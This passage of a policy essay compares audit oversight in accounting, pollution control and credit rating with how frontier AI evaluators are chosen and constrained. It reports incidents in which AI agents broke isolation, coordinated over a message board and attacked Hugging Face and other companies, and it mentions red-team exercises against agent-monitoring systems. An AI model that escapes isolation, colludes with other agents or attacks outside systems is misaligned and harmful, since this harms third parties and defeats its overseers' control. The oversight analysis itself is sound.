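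Honest firms also prepare for inspections. Logothetis recalled that large firms predict which clients the PCAOB is likely to choose, then send "an army of people" to go over the working papers for those clients' audits. This is legal and probably improves those audits, but it means that the deficiency rate partly measures how well a firm guesses which audits will be inspected. The obvious remedy is to select audits at random, but inspectors would then spend time on many easy audits.

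### Four firms, and whether a regulator would remove one

Eight firms dominated accounting in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five by 1998, and Andersen's collapse left four. Ho and Flook estimate that the four audit about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value.

A large company often has fewer than four audit firms to choose from. Suppose a bank wants to replace its auditor. Of the other three firms, one may be designing the bank's financial computer systems and another may be running its internal audit. Both would have to give up that work and wait before they could be independent. The remaining firm may already audit the bank's main rival.

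Many people in the business think that American authorities will never again risk destroying a Big Four firm. The best evidence is a 2005 case in which KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that had produced at least $11 billion in false losses, arguably a worse offense than shredding Enron's papers. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction if KPMG paid $456 million and accepted a monitor, partly because of the likely effect of an indictment on a market with only four large firms. The $50 million fine over the inspection lists is also consistent with this view, since a small certificate authority or laboratory that stole its overseer's inspection plans could hardly expect to survive.

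Other evidence suggests that regulators can still act against a large firm if they stop short of destroying it:

| Country | Firm | Action |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004 | EY | No new public audit clients for six months, over a business relationship with a client |
| Japan, 2006 | PwC's main affiliate | Two-month suspension from most statutory audits, over a client's false accounts |
| Germany, 2023 | EY | No new audits of listed and other public-interest companies for two years, over the Wirecard fraud |
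| China, 2024 | PwC's mainland firm | Six-month suspension and a large fine, over the property developer Evergrande |

The Japanese case shows why regulators still hesitate. Clients left the affiliate after its two-month suspension, and it closed in 2007. A temporary penalty can do permanent damage when an auditor's main asset is its reputation. Regulators can also fairly argue that most of the tens of thousands of people at a large firm had nothing to do with the offence.

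Andersen's clients coped with its end better than people sometimes imagine. More than 1,000 public companies found a new auditor within little over a year, often by following their old audit team to another firm. The lasting damage was to competition, because Andersen's people and clients went mostly to the four surviving large firms. Large firms can be punished, but probably nobody in Washington wants only three of them left.

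A ban on new clients looks like the most useful of these penalties for AI evaluators. It punishes the evaluator without interrupting assessments already under way, much like Chrome's phased removals of certificate authorities. Such a ban would have stopped BF Borgers from doubling in size.

### Who controls the overseer

To protect the PCAOB's members from political pressure, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally let only the SEC remove them, and only for good cause such as wilful abuse of authority. The campaign group Free Enterprise Fund and a small Nevada accounting firm that the board had criticised challenged this protection. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four in their favour. The Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause, so a second layer of protection gave the president too little control over the board's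 members. The Court struck out the protection but left the board in place, and since then the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will.

The majority had a serious point that voters should have some way of changing how the PCAOB uses its power to write binding rules, levy fees and end careers. But each new administration now tends to get a new board. The SEC replaced the whole board in 2017 and removed its chairman in 2021. In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, removed Erica Williams, who had chaired the board since 2022.

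In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. Supporters could reasonably argue that one agency would be simpler and more accountable than two. But the SEC would have had to rebuild a specialist inspection service while handling many other priorities.

In 2026, the SEC appointed Logothetis as chairman of the PCAOB, along with three other new members, and kept one member from the previous board. Such turnover is not new, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* expects lighter oversight from the new board, with looser enforcement and fewer new standards.

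The SEC also controls the PCAOB through its budget. It cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the PCAOB chairman's pay by 52 per cent, according to CFO Dive. Atkins described oversight of the board, including its budget, as "a crucial check" on its power over audit firms, in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, but the SEC still has to agree (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). If it does, the budget will have fallen by about an eighth in two years.

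One board member wanted deeper cuts to the budget. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* gives her argument that if the board had justified bigger budgets by pointing to rising deficiency rates, falling rates should justify smaller ones. But tying budgets to deficiency rates would give inspectors a financial interest in finding faults, and would cut inspections whenever they seemed to be working.

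Logothetis also wants to change how inspections work. He compares the PCAOB to the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks an airline's training and maintenance systems rather than inspecting each aircraft before passengers board. Inspectors would start from a firm's own quality controls and its assessment of which clients are risky, then question that assessment. They would still examine individual audits, perhaps more than now, but would concentrate on the greatest risks. This follows from his diagnosis of Andersen, and inspectors would waste less time on a company's inventory when the main risk is its tax bill.

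Concentrating inspections on quality controls has two weaknesses. The public could learn less, because criticism of those controls is the part of an inspection report that stays secret. The board is also weakening an independent check. In June 2026 it proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Logothetis has said that firms found parts of the new quality standard more expensive than expected.

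In August the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, including one for the global networks to which the largest firms belong (Bramwell (2026), *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It is too early to say that the audit firms have captured their regulator, and a chairman who knows from experience how firms prepare for inspections may be unusually good at catching them. But in July a law firm was already telling auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

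### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain has spent years trying to give its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a firmer legal basis. The construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, soon after KPMG had approved its accounts. A government review that year, led by John Kingman, found the FRC too weak and too close to the people it regulated, and recommended replacing it with a new authority. A compulsory levy would have replaced the FRC's partly voluntary funding, and the new authority could have punished company directors as well as accountants. Successive governments promised to legislate, but the reform stalled.

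British politicians have never dismissed the whole board of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) on a change of government, but they have left it for years without powers that their own review recommended. The FRC has still improved what it could. It persuaded the Big Four to separate the day-to-day management and finances of their audit and consulting businesses, though each remains one firm. In 2022 it took over the registration of auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, so it can now attach conditions to a firm's registration or suspend it. In 2023 it fined KPMG £21 million over Carillion.

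## What changes when auditors are not chosen and paid by the firms they audit

Cannabis growers and listed companies choose and pay whoever checks them, and regulators have mostly tried to limit the damage with inspections and rules. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists persuaded the pollution regulator to try changing the arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), and add that in every other market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

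### Cheap audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court, unhappy with government inspections, ordered highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

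The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the board had to recertify each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports.

Judging by the prices, this achieved little. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were worthless and barely read them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits on the grounds that the board wasn't using them.

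### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. Every auditor was paid the same fee from a central pool, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a randomly chosen fifth of the readings, unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

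In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted in both groups.

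### What the auditors reported, and what the plants did

The clearest sign of cheating was in the readings for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because an auditor who makes up a safe number never learns that the plant is clean.

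| Measure | Old rules (%) | New rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73 | 39 |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19 | 14 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 | 5 |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though they did not end them.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules. The same certified firms were fairly honest at some plants and dishonest at others, so better auditors did not cause the change, and stricter admission would not have solved the problem.

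About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 0.5 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to believe those readings.

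Honest audits led only the worst polluters to clean up, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The worst polluters were also the plants the board was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

The researchers estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the estimate of the harm from pollution is especially uncertain.

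### What the experiment could not show

The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail alone. Auditors would take a higher fee without improving their work if nobody checked it. Checks would do little if a plant could still reward leniency by rehiring the auditor. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

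There is some evidence for two parts of the Gujarat reform. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors at plants under the old rules seem to have become more accurate after a surprise check. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison. A gatekeeper that adopted a central fund but still let developers choose their evaluators could not count on getting Gujarat's results.

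The researchers also had an unusual advantage, because pollution has a true value that a second team can measure with the same equipment. They raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether industry would pay into one. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

In the same period, the four economists ran a parallel experiment on the board's own inspectors, which they published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors who used their own judgement found more of the extreme polluters, and the economists estimated that their visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. So although random selection is a good way to choose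 auditors, it can be a poor way to choose what to inspect. That is one reason to select inspections by risk, as the American audit regulator does for most of the audits it inspects.

Gujarat kept part of the scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* records that the board issued guidelines in 2015 requiring auditors to be assigned at random. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, has an interest in presenting it as a success, but the change was an achievement. Industry representatives had earlier petitioned the court to reconsider the judgment that created the audits, according to 3ie (2019), one of the study's funders.

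India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* notes that the rules provide for random assignment. They also create an agency to certify, register and monitor auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire registered auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts doubt the auditors will be independent. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that the rules leave gaps in who has authority over what. If regulators come to rely on audits that companies buy for themselves, the conflict of interest that random assignment is meant to prevent will return.

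### Credit rating agencies and the official list

In credit rating, by contrast, borrowers choose and pay the agencies that grade their bonds, although the US government keeps an official list of agencies. Banks shopped among these agencies before 2008. The grades reflect how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA, the safest, down to D.

American regulators gave these grades legal force. From 1936 banks could not hold bonds below a certain grade. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings in its own rules and accepted only those of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to Carrier Management (2013). It had not defined what an agency had to do to be recognized, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). Congress replaced this practice with a formal registration system in 2006.

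A credit rating agency can now register with the SEC if it has enough money and competent managers, can handle its conflicts of interest, and has large investors to vouch for it. SEC staff examine every registered agency each year. At one small agency, they found that the performance system encouraged analysts to produce ratings as fast as possible, regardless of quality. But the law forbids the SEC to regulate the content of ratings or the methods behind them. Staff therefore do not assess the quality of ratings, and the SEC (2025) warns that registration is not a "seal of approval". This is an odd form of gatekeeping, because registration gives an agency official status but investors must still judge for themselves whether its ratings are right.

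Registration has not made the market very competitive. There were ten registered agencies at the end of 2024. The three largest had 94 per cent of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 98.8 per cent in 2007. Their share is so high largely because of government bonds, where they have almost the whole market. In asset-backed securities, which bundle mortgages and other loans, their share was 67 per cent.

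Those bundles were central to the failures before 2008. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the agencies for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds, and found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. Bad assumptions about house prices would have caused errors even at an agency with no conflict of interest. But two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that commercial interests also affected ratings. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings widened when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

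### The plan to assign rating agencies

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop banks that issued such securities from choosing the agency that rated them first. The amendment, from Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker, would have had a board assign an agency to give each security its first rating. HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals* says the aim was to stop banks from "shopping around" for the highest grade.

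The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first, but its wording left room for argument about what the SEC had to do next. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* interprets the law as requiring the SEC to set up the system unless the agency found a better one. *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform*, from Sen. Roger Wicker's office, describes a duty to act only if the SEC decided that investors needed protection.

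In its December 2012 study, the SEC considered assigning rating agencies, changing how they are paid, and making it easier for agencies that had not been hired to publish their own ratings. It did not choose among these options and recommended a public discussion. Twenty-six experts attended that discussion in May 2013, and Star Tribune's *Franken's plan for ratings reform finds no SEC consensus* reports that it left the proposal unresolved. The senators pressed for rules that July, but the SEC never adopted the scheme.

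Critics objected mainly to the government's role. The American Securitization Forum, a trade group, complained of a "government-mandated, government-endorsed ratings assignment board". CEPR (2013), a left-leaning think tank, replied that the government already decided which agencies counted. It did, but choosing one agency for a particular bond goes further than approving ten. Investors might take the assigned rating as the government's own opinion and check less themselves. Congress had asked the SEC to study this danger, as well as how to set fees and whether the scheme would be constitutional. The Reason Foundation's *Letter to SEC Regarding Assigned Ratings* called the system well-intentioned but "highly vulnerable to unintended consequences".

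In *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall* (2013), Hall told the SEC on behalf of the campaign group Better Markets that the law's other reforms would not do enough about conflicts of interest.

The difficulty of measuring accuracy may deserve more weight than the arguments about government. An agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well, so somebody has to check how accurate it is. In Gujarat that took about ten days. A credit rating is a judgement about the chance of default, and it can take years and hundreds of bonds to show that an agency's judgements were too generous. This makes assignment harder to run well, but ratings are no easier to check when the issuer chooses the agency.

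Since then, smaller agencies have grown in "private" ratings, which only the borrower and selected investors see. Insurers use these ratings to work out how much capital they need. According to the SEC, insurance regulators have noted that small and medium agencies issue over 80 per cent of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Financial Times articles reproduced in *ESMA public response annex* (2026) report that private ratings were notches higher than the regulators' own scores. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, one of these agencies, from a rule against rating any client that supplies 10 per cent or more of the agency's revenue. More competition may reduce concentration, but while borrowers still choose the agency, it also lets them shop for a favourable rating among more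 agencies.

### What an AI version would need

An AI version of the Gujarat scheme would need pooled funding, which Anthropic and others have called for. Fees must cover honest work, including computing power, or evaluators will skimp on the work as Gujarat's auditors did. The scheme would also need a pool of evaluators, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Even choosing at random among three evaluators would take the choice away from the developer. Because each evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems, assignments should probably last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors.

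Someone with no stake in the results would have to assign evaluators, choosing from those that are qualified for the particular test and have no ties to the developer. Whoever makes the assignments would also need the power to make the developer give every assigned evaluator the same access. Otherwise a developer could still reward a friendly evaluator with better access to the model, even if it no longer paid for the evaluation.

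The hardest part would be re-running evaluations. A second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the first team's records, so the developer would have to keep that version available after releasing newer ones. Because there are so few evaluations a year, it would make sense to repeat a random portion of the tests in each one. Gujarat's pay formula would need changing because rewarding agreement with the second team could penalise thoroughness. Scoring the AI safety institutes against their middle result would have the same problem. It would be better to reward whichever team gets the model to do something the other team missed, since others can confirm that result by repeating it.

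Some of an evaluator's conclusions cannot be checked this way. A judgement that a model has a one per cent chance of causing a disaster, for example, is more like a credit rating than a smoke reading. Random assignment and pooled fees could still protect the evaluator from pressure, but its pay could not depend on whether it was right.

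## How AI evaluators are chosen today

For now, a frontier AI developer usually decides who evaluates its models, what the evaluators can see, how long they have and what they may publish. Most developers are not yet required to hire an outside auditor, as a court required of polluting plants in Gujarat, although those plants could pick a lenient one. EU rules have begun to call for some outside evaluation, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessments as helpful "in appropriate contexts", which leaves its members to judge what is appropriate.

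### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Developers repeatedly use a small group of evaluators. In a survey reply published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model.

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept free use of the developers' models. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. Its founder, Barnes, explains that METR needs a lot of money because it has to compete with developers for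 staff who can follow the developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or secretly work against them, started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a security company funded by venture capital, and its customers include AI developers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

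A commercial tester has the same incentive to please its client as a cannabis laboratory, and sometimes a stronger one. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire had declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a financial interest in that developer's goodwill, even if it isn't paid for the assessment.

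### What developers allow

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. Later agreements have given evaluators more freedom:

| Evaluation | What the evaluator could see | Who controlled publication |
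|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, with raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Internal data on computing power, staff numbers and use of AI; about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

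METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic cannot veto such conclusions, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it controls much of the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers go faster.

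METR dealt with this about as well as it could, by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to take METR's word on how the missing evidence supports the estimate, and METR admits that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

An unusual condition in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with the company's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The condition protects OpenAI from an evaluator who misunderstands a casual remark, but it also makes it hard to report concerns that an engineer mentions informally.

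How much access evaluators should get is also disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Both companies had also signed a White House accord committing them to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR staff now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI instead gives each of its four assessors (Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce) the access it considers necessary for an agreed task. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

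Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues, fairly, that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Evaluators who can look around a company may find problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement, which evaluators with a fixed task and set of files would probably miss.

METR can avoid negotiating by testing a model after its release. It tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025, and lists those tests as having "no company involvement". But outsiders can't do this with models that a developer uses only internally, and one of those models caused the most serious incident of 2026.

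### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a collection of hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 28 July METR published proposals for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log every incident and have independent researchers examine the worst. The next day METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, agreed to examine the OpenAI incident.

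OpenAI asked for the investigation and limited the dates it covered (Fortune, 2026). Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist carried it out. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. Six resembled questions METR had proposed the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking exercises themselves had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was reasonable to ask, since many of the exercises were impossible to complete as instructed, but it was also the question most likely to provide an excuse for the misbehaviour.

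The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The period covered by the agreement ended on 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that.

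OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. It supplied about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But it could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to request data and wait for OpenAI to provide it.

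At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit it received almost 1,200, found with a simple search, which covered every agent seen to use the message board. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. An evaluator that depends on a developer for evidence should always check in a similar way whether that evidence is complete, because a developer can mislead it with an unrepresentative selection of genuine files.

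Six days was far too short for three people to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. It made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The team could not rule out that it had lied. Wijk and colleagues think a person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes.

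They took no payment from OpenAI but estimate that they used about $400,000 in free credits for its models. That might pay for an entire audit at the lowest level of assurance, based on a guess in *Frontier AI Auditing*. So an evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on a developer to cover much of the cost of its work.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement, which it had agreed from the start to let the team describe. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in places they mark in the text. One marked passage concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the team changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI's account of the incident drew partly on the investigation, but the team did not see that account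 before publication or check its claims.

These were generous terms from a company that had no duty to let anyone in, and the public learned far more from the report than from OpenAI's earlier statements. But the same terms would be inadequate for an accident investigation. After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself what is relevant and publishes its findings without the airline's approval.

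After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have found these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Freedman leads an organisation that campaigns for licensed evaluators, but the point holds whether or not evaluators should be licensed.

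### How independent is METR?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

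The criticism about access is the most serious, because METR cannot make a developer answer a question, keep a model available or let its staff return next year. Its funding gives it some protection, since donors would still pay its salaries if a developer shut it out, and it could tell the public what had happened. A commercial tester in that position might lose a large part of its income. Personal ties are a lesser concern, because friends can be honest with one another and METR's disclosures are much franker than those of most audit firms.

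Voluntary work can still improve what developers do. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get around Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The testers at OpenAI found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI reports in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

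A stronger legal position would not give evaluators a settled method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Good results on a developer's tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but was writing in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, redactions do more harm in AI than in accounting. Investors can know what a sound audit involves without seeing the auditor's working papers, but AI researchers are still working out what a sound evaluation is and need to see one another's evidence.

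### Attempts to set common rules

Evaluators and researchers have begun to write their own rules. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing but does not conduct audits. He led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with authors from many organisations. It describes four levels of assurance, the highest of which requires continuous checks meant to withstand deliberate deception. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the second-lowest as an early goal for the most advanced ones.

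AVERI's levels grade audits, so it has no list of approved auditors and can't expel anyone. A gatekeeper could still use the levels by requiring every evaluator to state the level its audit reached. The Hugging Face investigation would probably rank near the bottom, even though its authors were skilled, because it relied so heavily on data that OpenAI supplied.

The AI Evaluator Forum brings evaluators together. METR helped write the forum's AEF-1 standard, according to METR's *Careers*, and the forum also published the open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Evaluators know best which contract terms get in the way of honest work. But they also have an interest in setting conditions they already meet, and American accountants' experience with peer review before Enron shows the risk of letting a profession police itself. Nobody can be expelled for breaking the open letter,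 because it has signatories rather than members.

A minimum standard shared by evaluators may be valuable mainly as a bargaining position. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's demands can go to another, but switching stops being worthwhile if the leading evaluators all refuse to work below the same minimum. This would work only while they all keep refusing, and a consulting firm that wanted the business could offer to work below that minimum.

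In 2026 an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on best practice, which UK AISI describes as support for third-party evaluators. Following the guidance is voluntary and gives an evaluator no official status.

Insurers have gone further towards acting as gatekeepers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, and accredits the firms that audit companies against it. It can therefore refuse to accept an auditor's work, a power that neither AVERI nor an open letter has. Insurers also have a good reason to want strict audits, because they pay when an insured product does harm. That incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because a policy has a maximum payout and the insurer pays no more for a catastrophe than for any accident that reaches the limit. The standard is mostly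 relevant to businesses worried about leaked data or false answers from a customer-service agent, and a certificate is not evidence about the dangers of the underlying frontier model.

### Governments as evaluators

The British government began building its own evaluation team in November 2023 so that ministers would not have to rely on what developers told them. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the team's purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. The team's access to developers' systems has depended on their consent. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's voluntary agreements with the two institutes. Under these agreements, the British team had been running weekly tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using non-public tools.

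In the United States, government testing has become harder to refuse. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated explicitly that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. That seems right, because a developer that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its best products will not regard a request for early access as optional.

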